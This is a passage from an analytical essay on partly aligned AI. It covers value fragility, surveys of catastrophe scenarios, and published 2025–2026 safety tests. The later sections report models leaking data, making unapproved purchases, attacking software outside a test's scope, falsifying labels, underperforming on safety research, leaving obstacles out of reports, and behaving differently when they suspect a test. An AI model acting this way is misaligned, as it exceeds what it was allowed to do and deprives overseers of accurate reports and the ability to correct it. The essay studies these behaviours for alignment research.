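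Part 1 of the essay is the named scenario that most resembles partly aligned AI, because a system that does well at the measurable part of its task and badly at the part nobody measures may still follow many of its principal's wishes for years. The median estimate for this scenario was about the same as for the hostile superintelligence scenario. But systems that optimize only for measurable results could also be badly misaligned, and partly aligned AI might contribute to any of the other scenarios.

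The war scenario leaves out most of what Clifton and colleagues study, because its immediate cause has to be a deliberate human act, such as using nuclear weapons. If two loyal AI systems started a war that neither government wanted, the war would fit none of the five descriptions, and a careful respondent would put it under "other". That option had the highest median, at 20%, and some respondents described what they had in mind. Clarke and colleagues report that nobody had publicly written up most of these scenarios, but they don't say in their summary how many involved conflict between AI systems or partial alignment, so it's unclear how much of the 20% reflects either.

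Individual answers varied widely. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the medians for different scenarios may come from somewhat different groups.

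In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riche, tried to use the results to compare fields of research. He matched each scenario with the field that might prevent it, and found that work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on the hard version of alignment, and that work on partial alignment would be as important as work on alignment. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw these conclusions from such uncertain answers. He added that the scenarios overlap and that fields don't match them one to one, since better cooperation would probably reduce both war and catastrophic misalignment. Riche answered that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across several fields, and that the results still have some value if nobody has better numbers. Both points seem fair, but the case for giving partial alignment equal weight depends on Riche's matching of scenarios to fields, which the respondents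 didn't do themselves.

The whole survey is also conditional on an existential catastrophe. It can help show how partly aligned AI might contribute to a catastrophe, but not how common such AI is in worlds without one, which are the worlds most likely to be missing from the two-term sum.

### Middling outcomes with other causes

A survey scale that runs from extremely good to extremely bad outcomes measures how well things turn out for humanity, not how loyal the AI is. The probability researchers give to the middle of that scale is therefore not an estimate of how likely partly aligned AI is.

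Fully aligned AI can produce a middling or bad outcome if its principals want bad things. The post on AI and the expected value of the future makes this point about concentrated power. Society now reflects the wishes of many people, which are usually more moderate than those of one person picked at random, but a perfectly loyal AI might let a single sociopath get what he wants.

Many of the harms that worry researchers involve an AI doing what its principal wants, such as writing propaganda for its owner. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion the figure was 77%, and for powerful AI with badly set goals it was only 46%.

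Partly aligned AI is compatible with any outcome on the scale. Carlsmith's electrical-grid AI neglects one town during storms, but the world could still be extremely good if engineers noticed and fixed the fault. A military AI with a grudge against one rival could start a war that ends in extinction. An outcome can also fall short because humanity wastes its opportunities, even if its AI has no faults. This is one reason the estimate in Forethought's *Better Futures* combines likely survival with a future far below the best feasible one.

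The share of middling outcomes can be a poor guide to the share of partly aligned worlds, as the invented shares from the first example (20% severely misaligned, 50% partly aligned, 30% fully aligned) show. If outcomes are middling in none of the severely misaligned worlds, 40% of the partly aligned ones and 30% of the fully aligned ones, then 29% of all worlds have middling outcomes, and nearly a third of those have fully aligned AI. If the partly aligned share is then halved to 25% and the fully aligned share rises to 55%, the share of middling outcomes falls only to 26.5%. A survey that asked about outcomes would barely detect the change. To estimate the partly aligned share, researchers would have to ask first how AI systems will treat their principals' wishes, and then how things will turn out.

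## Whether a nearly aligned AI produces a nearly good outcome

How well people would live with a nearly aligned AI depends on how quickly the future loses value as the AI's goals move away from theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the value to stay close to zero until the AI is almost fully aligned, and then jump. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks it may level off well before full alignment, so that small errors would matter little. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, worries that it drops below zero before alignment is complete, which would make some nearly aligned AIs worse than AIs with no interest in people at all.

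### Yudkowsky's case for a threshold

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He thinks that losing just one of the many things people value can sometimes ruin all the rest.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. An AI that shared every human value except the wish not to repeat the same thing forever would search for the best possible experience, then fill the galaxy with minds that live through that one moment again and again. Each moment might be wonderful, but he thinks the whole would be nearly worthless. Carlsmith picks out two more of Yudkowsky's examples. An AI that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in a permanent simulation, and one that didn't care about consciousness might build a thriving civilisation that nobody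 experiences.

Yudkowsky thinks more than one possible omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be. He has compared the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

He and Soares nevertheless deny that alignment is all-or-nothing. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that an imperfectly aligned AI could produce an excellent future, and that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they consider partial alignment "still likely to be catastrophic", and they don't expect a mostly aligned AI to produce a mostly acceptable future. They give no figure for how closely aligned an AI would have to be to avoid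 catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time in the near future for many reasons that won't lead to a good outcome. The 95% describes behaviour under present conditions, whereas the boredom example is about goals. An AI might act nicely that often because its goals are close to human goals, or because acting nicely currently serves whatever goals it has. Researchers can study weak AIs in detail, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those will differ in many important ways from the first AI powerful enough that mistakes would be irreversible.

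In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky also gives a reason why values might go wrong more easily than beliefs. An AI with a false belief about bridges can learn from its mistake when its bridges fall down, but nothing in the world corrects a slightly wrong goal that produces good behaviour in every test.

Carlsmith has seen no fully formal argument for fragility, and the closest he has found is "extremal Goodhart". This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being useful once people aim for it. For example, better exam results usually go with better teaching among ordinary schools, but if someone searched through every possible way to raise results, the very highest scores would probably come from leaking the answers. Similarly, two sets of values can agree across all familiar choices but disagree completely about the best possible universe. If the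 correlation between an AI's values and human values disappears entirely at that extreme, the universe that is best by the AI's values will be no better for people than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it doesn't establish when or why the correlation would disappear.

### Optimising for only some of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about one way a nearly aligned AI can fail to produce a nearly good outcome. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better, but limited resources make it impossible to maximize all of them at once. The person gives an AI a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the AI maximizes that goal.

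Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of people's engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value and the limit on resources are

value = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the one before. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the AI to maximise A + B.

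Suppose, as an invented example, that A and B begin at 1, C and D begin at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. The total value is 16. As the AI moves resources equally into A and B, the total rises at first, because A and B had been neglected, and it peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. The AI keeps moving resources, and when A and B reach 7, C and D are down to 1 and the total is back to 16. At the end, A and B are about 7.07, C and D are zero, and the total is 14.1. Between those last two points, the AI gains 0.14 points on its own goal and the designers lose 1.9.

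Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If diversity, for example, were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

That alone needn't be a disaster, but their stronger theorem shows that it can be under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or gets harder to increase. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The person can then end up arbitrarily badly off, however sensibly they chose the attributes that the goal mentions.

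The theorem doesn't imply that every incomplete goal is catastrophic. The next table shows how much of the best achievable value people get when the AI's goal is the simple sum of one, two, three or all four attributes. The resource limit is the same, and the lowest possible level is again zero. The last column is a variation not in the paper, in which value is A × B × C × D, so losing any attribute makes the others worthless.

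| Attributes in the AI's goal | Share of the best value if values add | Share of the best value if values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 of 4 | 71% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 87% | 0% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

A more complete goal produces a steadily better outcome if the values of its attributes add together. If they multiply, a single omitted attribute that falls to zero makes the whole outcome worthless, so a goal that covers three attributes but still omits one is no better than a goal that covers only one. Yudkowsky thinks about boredom this way, as a value whose omission would ruin the outcome even if the others were kept. Adding values can also produce a sharp threshold if an omitted attribute can go far below zero. For example, community well-being could turn into misery that outweighs any amount of revenue.

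The theorem also assumes that the person sets the goal once and never changes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what happens when people can do more. In the example, an AI that had to leave C and D exactly as it found them could do no harm, but it couldn't do any good either, because there would be no spare resources for A and B. They doubt that such an AI would be easy to build, because it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

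Regular correction works better in the example. If the designers switch the AI off when all four attributes reach 5, they get the best possible outcome even though the AI's goal left out half of what they care about. In general, they could keep revising the goal to cover whatever they currently care about most. This requires an AI that doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. An AI that wasted resources could do unlimited damage between corrections, so the only safe choice would be to turn it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with other work on making badly specified goals less dangerous by limiting how hard an AI optimises.

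### Grace's reply that small errors may be harmless

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that leaving something out completely is a strange test of whether value is fragile. A face drawn without a nose doesn't look normal, but that doesn't mean that faces are fragile, or that a machine trained on photographs will forget noses. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and someone writing down all human values from memory might likewise forget boredom. Grace guesses that the plan when Yudkowsky wrote his essay was something like writing values down in this way. Modern AI instead learns from many examples, and image generators nearly always produce normal faces.

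In the website example, giving an attribute too little weight can do much less harm than leaving it out. Suppose the AI's goal includes all four attributes but gives community well-being only half the correct weight. The result is 97% of the best value if values add and 76% if they multiply. If the AI ignores well-being and values multiply, the result is zero. At nine-tenths of the correct weight, the result is above 99% in both cases.

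These results depend on the example's assumption that each further gain in an attribute takes more resources than the last. If the AI could exchange resources between attributes at a fixed one-for-one rate, it would give nothing to an attribute with 99% of the correct weight, because the other three would always be a slightly better use of resources. A small error would then have the same effect as an omission, and if values multiply, everything would be lost. Learned goals with errors in the weights could therefore still be fragile, depending on the choices the AI faces as well as the size of the errors.

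Grace also argues that human values cover a range, rather than a single point that an AI has to hit. People would probably disagree to some extent even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A slightly misaligned AI might therefore have values that its principal could have ended up with. If so, a future run by that AI would be no worse, on average, than one run by another human.

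A larger region surrounds this one and contains agents whose values are worse but who behave acceptably because it is in their interest. Many malicious people do little harm for this reason. Grace expects the larger region to shrink for very capable AI, which would have less to fear from punishment. In her view, how closely aligned an AI must be to produce a good outcome is a quantitative question that nobody has answered.

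Grace calls the gap between an AI's values and the values its developers intended *d*, and describes two ways it could become too large. First, training uses a limited number of examples, so the AI will learn a slightly wrong version of the values, though more data should reduce this error. Second, training might produce an AI that has its own goals and pretends to share the developers' values until it is free to act. Those goals could be almost anything, so *d* would probably be unacceptably large. If developers avoid the second outcome, Grace finds it plausible that *d* will be very small.

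Soares replied to the face comparison that if someone asks an AI for the most face-like image possible, the result won't look human. Another critic pointed out that people don't use image generators this way. The image that a generator rates as most typical is an ordinary face, and strange images appear only when someone searches for the image that scores highest on a face detector. But a person who asks an AI for a good essay wants something close to the best essay, not the most typical one, so an AI that pursues goals may search for extremes more than an image generator does.

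It is disputed how far a nearly aligned AI would push its learned values to extremes. People who want friends don't look for whatever would most strongly trigger the part of their brain that recognises friends, and an AI with learned values might not either. People can reliably tell whether a picture shows a face, but they are much worse at telling whether a plan would lead to a good world, which is more worrying. Some plans that look excellent to both the trainers and the AI may be terrible, and more training data won't help if people have labelled those plans as good.

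### Extreme optimisation and concentrated power

Carlsmith thinks the case for fragility depends on how hard the AI optimises. If its values are very different from ours, mild optimisation is enough to cause trouble, since a world with a moderate number of paperclips and little else would be poor for people. But many nearly aligned AIs might, for example, try to be helpful, honest and harmless with slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. In ordinary situations, such an AI would mostly do what a properly aligned AI would do, and it would probably take some kind of extreme search to make it behave differently. Carlsmith considers it an open question how extreme the search must be.

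If nothing limits the argument, it also applies to differences between people's values, so one person's ideal universe might be worthless to another. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with one in which people live in simulations, and by Yudkowsky's standard those friends would destroy nearly all value. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering. But if each group pursued its goal to the limit, the first would fill the universe with joy and the second would leave it empty.

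Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track. You can take any of the trains along that stretch, but the lines then split and end up on opposite sides of the map.

This reasoning implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, perhaps not even a later version of themselves. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that makes paperclips. If he is right, the future can still be valuable under values that differ at least as much as those people's do, so the curve can't be a spike at exactly one set of values. But an AI's values could differ from human values by much more than people's values differ from one another's, so this doesn't show that an AI's values will be close enough.

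Carlsmith finds no strong reason to think fragility matters less if no single agent controls the future, although many people expect it to. If several AIs divide up the universe, and one makes paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, people are no better off than if a single AI made only paperclips. Having many AIs raises the chance that one shares your values exactly, but that chance could still be tiny. He takes seriously the idea that agents who have to live with one another might produce something healthier than a division of territory, but he wants an explanation of how.

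Fragility also affects whether an AI tries to take over, because the AI may dislike a future run by humans as much as humans dislike one run by the AI. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed attempt at zero, and a future under human control at *v*. If it considers nothing else, it will attempt a takeover when its percentage chance of success is higher than *v*. A 6% chance is enough if *v* is 5, but the chance must be above 99% if *v* is 99. These numbers are invented, but Carlsmith makes the same general point, that near agreement with people can hold an AI back when takeover is risky, but even a 1% improvement may be worth taking over for when takeover is extremely easy.

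Fragility also matters for conflict risk between AIs, by the same logic. In the earlier bargaining example, an AI without spite accepts any share above 30 of the 100 points. Now suppose the AIs' values overlap, so that each considers a rival's point to be worth 0.3 of its own. Each will then accept any share above about 13. If a rival's point is worth more than about 0.43, both AIs prefer every possible split to war. But if slightly different values make the rival's share worthless, each AI again accepts only shares above 30, even though both are nearly aligned with the same humanity.

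### Tomasik's near misses

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers AIs that end up close to human values but produce a much worse outcome than an indifferent AI would. He uses "near miss" to mean a case where alignment narrowly fails and the result is enormous harm, whereas in ordinary safety work the term means an accident that almost happened and hurt nobody.

Tomasik's simplest example is SignFlip. Developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but a single error reverses the sign. The AI minimises them instead, spreading extreme suffering through every galaxy it can reach. A more accurate description of human values would make this outcome worse. He treats this as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with hardware faults, and independent teams could check each other's work.

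He gives a real case of a reversed instruction. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of random letters would have done no harm.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but the AI's model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the beings it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or worse. Tomasik considers this scenario perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip. The suffering would be much less intense, because it is a side effect rather than the AI's aim, but there could still be an astronomical amount of it. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create such beings.

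Tomasik finds milder versions of the pattern among people. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free. Traders trap animals to supply these buyers, often in terrible conditions, and hunters sometimes wait nearby to catch the released animals again. If nobody cared about animals, this trade wouldn't exist. He still thinks that human concern for animals probably prevents more suffering than it causes.

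How much harm a reversal could do depends on what people want. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that works to prevent suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a reversed version could create all the rest. On this calculation, trying to give an AI a concern for suffering does harm on average if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. The same problem doesn't arise for rare things that people want more of, such as intense happiness, because a reversed AI could remove only the little that would otherwise exist. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether it should change what anyone does.

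Tomasik compares near-miss risk with the Laffer curve from economics. A government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0%, and none at 100% because nobody would bother to earn taxable income, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Similarly, near misses would be extremely unlikely with no alignment research, because AI wouldn't be aimed at human values at all, and they wouldn't happen with perfect alignment. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more alignment research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak humanity is on. Tomasik suggests that people worried about near misses should support research on avoiding them specifically, since changing the total amount of alignment research is an imprecise way to reduce the risk.

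Tomasik's curve shows only the risk from near misses, not from other sources of suffering. He says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion on whether near-miss AIs would cause more suffering overall than paperclip-making AIs or fully aligned ones. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough of human values to avoid creating the very worst agony. A paperclip-making AI would lack those values, and might simulate suffering creatures if that helped its calculations. Some near-miss AIs might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious beings than an aligned AI would. But outcomes like SignFlip could be so terrible that even a very small chance of them outweighs these considerations.

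SignFlip is also a doubtful example of partial alignment. Its code is one symbol away from correct, but the AI does the opposite of what its principals want in every respect. Measured by how well its goals match their wishes, it belongs at the far left of the graph or beyond it. MisconfiguredMinds is a better example because that AI pursues much of what people asked for. There is therefore a dip among partly aligned AIs only if cases like MisconfiguredMinds are common and severe, and Tomasik does not estimate how common they are.

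### Where each curve puts partly aligned worlds

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly describing an AI so powerful that people can no longer correct it. The remainder in the two-term sum consists of worlds where no misalignment catastrophe has happened, and in many of those, people can still correct the AI. The result on regular correction suggests that such a world could go well even if its AI leaves out half of what people value. The same AI could fall below the threshold a few years later if it became powerful enough to resist correction or too fast for its overseers to keep up with.

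Once AI controls the future, the three curves have very different consequences. The table uses invented values, with a severely misaligned future worth zero and a fully aligned one worth 100. The last two columns show how much the expected value changes when one percentage point of probability moves from one group to another.

| Shape of the curve | Value of a partly aligned future | Moving one point from severe to partial | Moving one point from partial to full |
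|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Tolerance for error | 90 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Dip | −50 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

If a good outcome requires alignment above a high threshold, partly aligned worlds count as failures. The sum of misalignment risk and conflict risk then needs no third term, as long as the misalignment estimate includes these worlds. A forecaster who imagines a violent takeover may easily leave out a future in which a polite, popular AI gradually fills the galaxy with something worthless.

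If there is wide tolerance for error, these worlds count as successes in estimates of how good the future's values are, but not necessarily in estimates of how likely conflict is. An AI whose values fall well within Grace's region could still have the gaps in Clifton and colleagues' fault tree.

If nearly aligned AI produces worse outcomes than ordinary misalignment, estimates need to treat partly aligned worlds as a separate group and account for their severity as well as their probability. The two-term sum gives every catastrophe the same weight, whether the future is empty or full of suffering minds. A forecaster could assign near misses the right probability and still greatly underestimate their harm by averaging them with ordinary failures.

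## What tests of 2025 and 2026 systems show about degrees of alignment

Developers and government testers now publish figures that might show how aligned existing systems are. None of the models they tested is simply aligned or misaligned, and how often a model departs from its principal's wishes varies widely between tests. A set of rates therefore describes a model better than the single degree of alignment used in the threshold, tolerance and dip curves.

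### Two models on five tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its report on the model's abilities and safety, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concludes that Astra is better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one test, the models worked with office software such as email and sales tools. OpenAI designed the tasks to be tricky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Astra did something unintended, such as leaking data or making an unapproved purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. A second test began just after the model had met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Sol failed to respect the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly where little was at stake.

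In a third test, OpenAI had each model produce the next turn in 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent. An automated monitor flagged 73 cases from Sol and 34 from Astra as behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged no cases from either model at its higher level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

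Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the models a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100.

The fifth test reverses the order of the models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave them difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. The attacks touched no real systems, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off.

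| Test | Departure counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricky office tasks | Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Barriers at work | Not respecting the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Seriously objectionable action | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Simulated research | False data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Simulated cybersecurity | Completed attack outside the test | 6.3% | 29.2% |

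Astra does better than Sol on four of the five tests but much worse on the fifth, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same quantity. The simple average of the five rates is 25% for Sol and 10% for Astra, but Astra's rate of attacks on outsiders is nearly five times Sol's. A forecaster of conflict has some reason to give the attack test extra weight, since a fight between AI systems might start with something more like an unrequested attack on another organisation than an unapproved purchase.

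Astra's rates differ across tests by a factor of more than 400, largely because most of the testers chose hard cases. The replayed coding tasks come closest to ordinary use, though OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from its customers' work.

A model's rates for different kinds of misbehaviour can also vary within a single test. In the office tasks, Astra's rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions, 4.3% for data leaks and zero for destructive actions. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user first, unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%, but leaks stayed about the same at 4.5%.

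Finding no cases in a test also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs of Apollo's task in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the statistical rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 20,000, and this limit applies only to prompts like that one.

A company must still make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

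### Instructions that leave room for doubt

The system card also gives results from AISI's cybersecurity test. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly. These two figures are comparable with each other and suggest that clearer wording can cut the rate about thirtyfold. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why the 12% is so much lower than the 29.2% published later that month.

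Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting, is evidence against reading the drop to 0.4% as a sign that Astra was intent-aligned in Christiano's sense and had merely misunderstood what the testers wanted. AISI examined a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead to attacks and found that Astra had considered the scope of the test in all of them. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

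OpenAI similarly describes misaligned behaviour in coding as a mixture of overeagerness to finish the task and too permissive a reading of the user's instructions. An employee who behaved this way wouldn't be working against the employer, but wouldn't quite be trying to do what the employer wants either. The yes-or-no definition of alignment doesn't fit such a case well.

Astra tried to ask for permission for certain actions 81% of the time, whereas Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. But 27% of the time, Astra went ahead after receiving only automated replies, sometimes after recognising that they were automated. Consulting the principal is the main safeguard in Clifton and colleagues' fault tree for conflict, and these results suggest that an AI can ask for permission without waiting for a real answer.

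### Rare departures by more capable models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases much of its assessment on an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, describes its use on Claude Mythos Preview. An AI investigator held 2,300 sessions with the model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a separate AI judge scored the results on roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour.

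Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, but its results for other models were more mixed. It reported that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but got slightly worse on a few, including how easily a harmful system prompt could make it misbehave. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same low overall rate of misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5, but a higher rate in some areas.

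A model that is better aligned on average can still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic considered this model both its best aligned so far and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often, but it was more capable, so it could do more harm when it did. To take an invented example, a model that departs from its principal's wishes half as often but does ten times as much damage each time causes five times as much expected damage.

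AISI later recorded departures by a related model, Mythos 5, outside any simulation. During cybersecurity tests with live internet access, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the tests, in 10 of the runs, though it did not regard them as 19 separate incidents. Two of the actions came from one of Sol's 35 runs. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, which implies that 9 of its 43 runs (21%) were affected. One run in 35 is too little evidence to compare with Sol's 6.3% in the simulation, and the tasks were different.

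### Consistent and erratic departures

Suppose one AI fails at each of ten kinds of task one time in ten, and another does nine kinds perfectly but always fails at the tenth. Both have a failure rate of 10%. The first is slightly unreliable at everything, while the second might have a goal of its own that matters only for one kind of task, such as arranging its own replacement.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

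error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is zero if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches one if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

When a task is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, an AI that passes with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p*, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). The first AI in the example has an error of 0.10 on each task, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. The second AI's error-incoherence is zero because all its error comes from bias.

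Repetition helps only with errors that vary between attempts. Taking the majority result of three independent attempts would cut the first AI's failure rate from 10% to 2.8% but leave the second's unchanged. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. They point out that this is rarely practical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

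Hägele and colleagues tested o4-mini, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, they trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As size increased, the models improved faster at learning the right target than at pursuing it reliably.

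Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, takeovers like those in Carlsmith's argument become less likely, because they require an AI to plan consistently. The risk of conflict wouldn't necessarily fall, since an accident caused by one side's AI can provoke the other side's AI.

This result is limited evidence because the tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models become more capable. The models they used are also much weaker than Astra.

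A failure can have a high share of variance and still be purposeful, because the formula measures only how much outcomes differ between runs. If AISI's cybersecurity test is treated as a single task that Astra passed in 70.8% of runs, the formula attributes 71% of Astra's error to variance, so its failures look mostly erratic. Yet completing an attack takes a series of steps towards the same end. An AI that in effect chose at random whether to pursue a bad goal, and then pursued it competently, would also look incoherent.

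OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra did systematically worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on otherwise identical tasks described as work on AI capabilities. In the comparison, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capabilities tasks. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that Astra might find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them. Someone who saw only the 10% would probably take it for a lack of ability. AISI's separate test for sabotage of safety research had found no instances in Astra.

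### Models that suspect a test

The rate of misaligned behaviour in tests is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes some direct evidence that this happens. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

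A simple calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Let *q* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and suppose that it then behaves perfectly. If it departs from its principal's wishes at rate *r* in the other runs, then

measured rate = (1 − *q*) × *r*

A measured rate of 3% would mean a true rate of 6% when the model suspects nothing if *q* is 50%, and 60% if *q* is 95%. Testers don't know *q* because they can count only the suspicions that a model writes down.

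OpenAI tried to allow for this in the replayed coding tasks by excluding every case in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this filter would miss cases in which a model suspected a test without writing so in its reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the system card covers only three evaluations when it compares how often the two models reasoned about being graded. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic and adds that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Test awareness seems to be growing, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

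Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it knew weren't real, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. A model isn't very safe if it is harmless only when it correctly judges what is real.

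*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, rejects all general conclusions about alignment drawn from counts of flags on everyday tasks. That seems too strong for comparing how two models behave in everyday work, where such counts are useful evidence. The objection is much more persuasive for far more capable AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about nice behaviour under present conditions apply as much when the rate of such behaviour is 99.9% as when it is 95%.

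### From one agent to several

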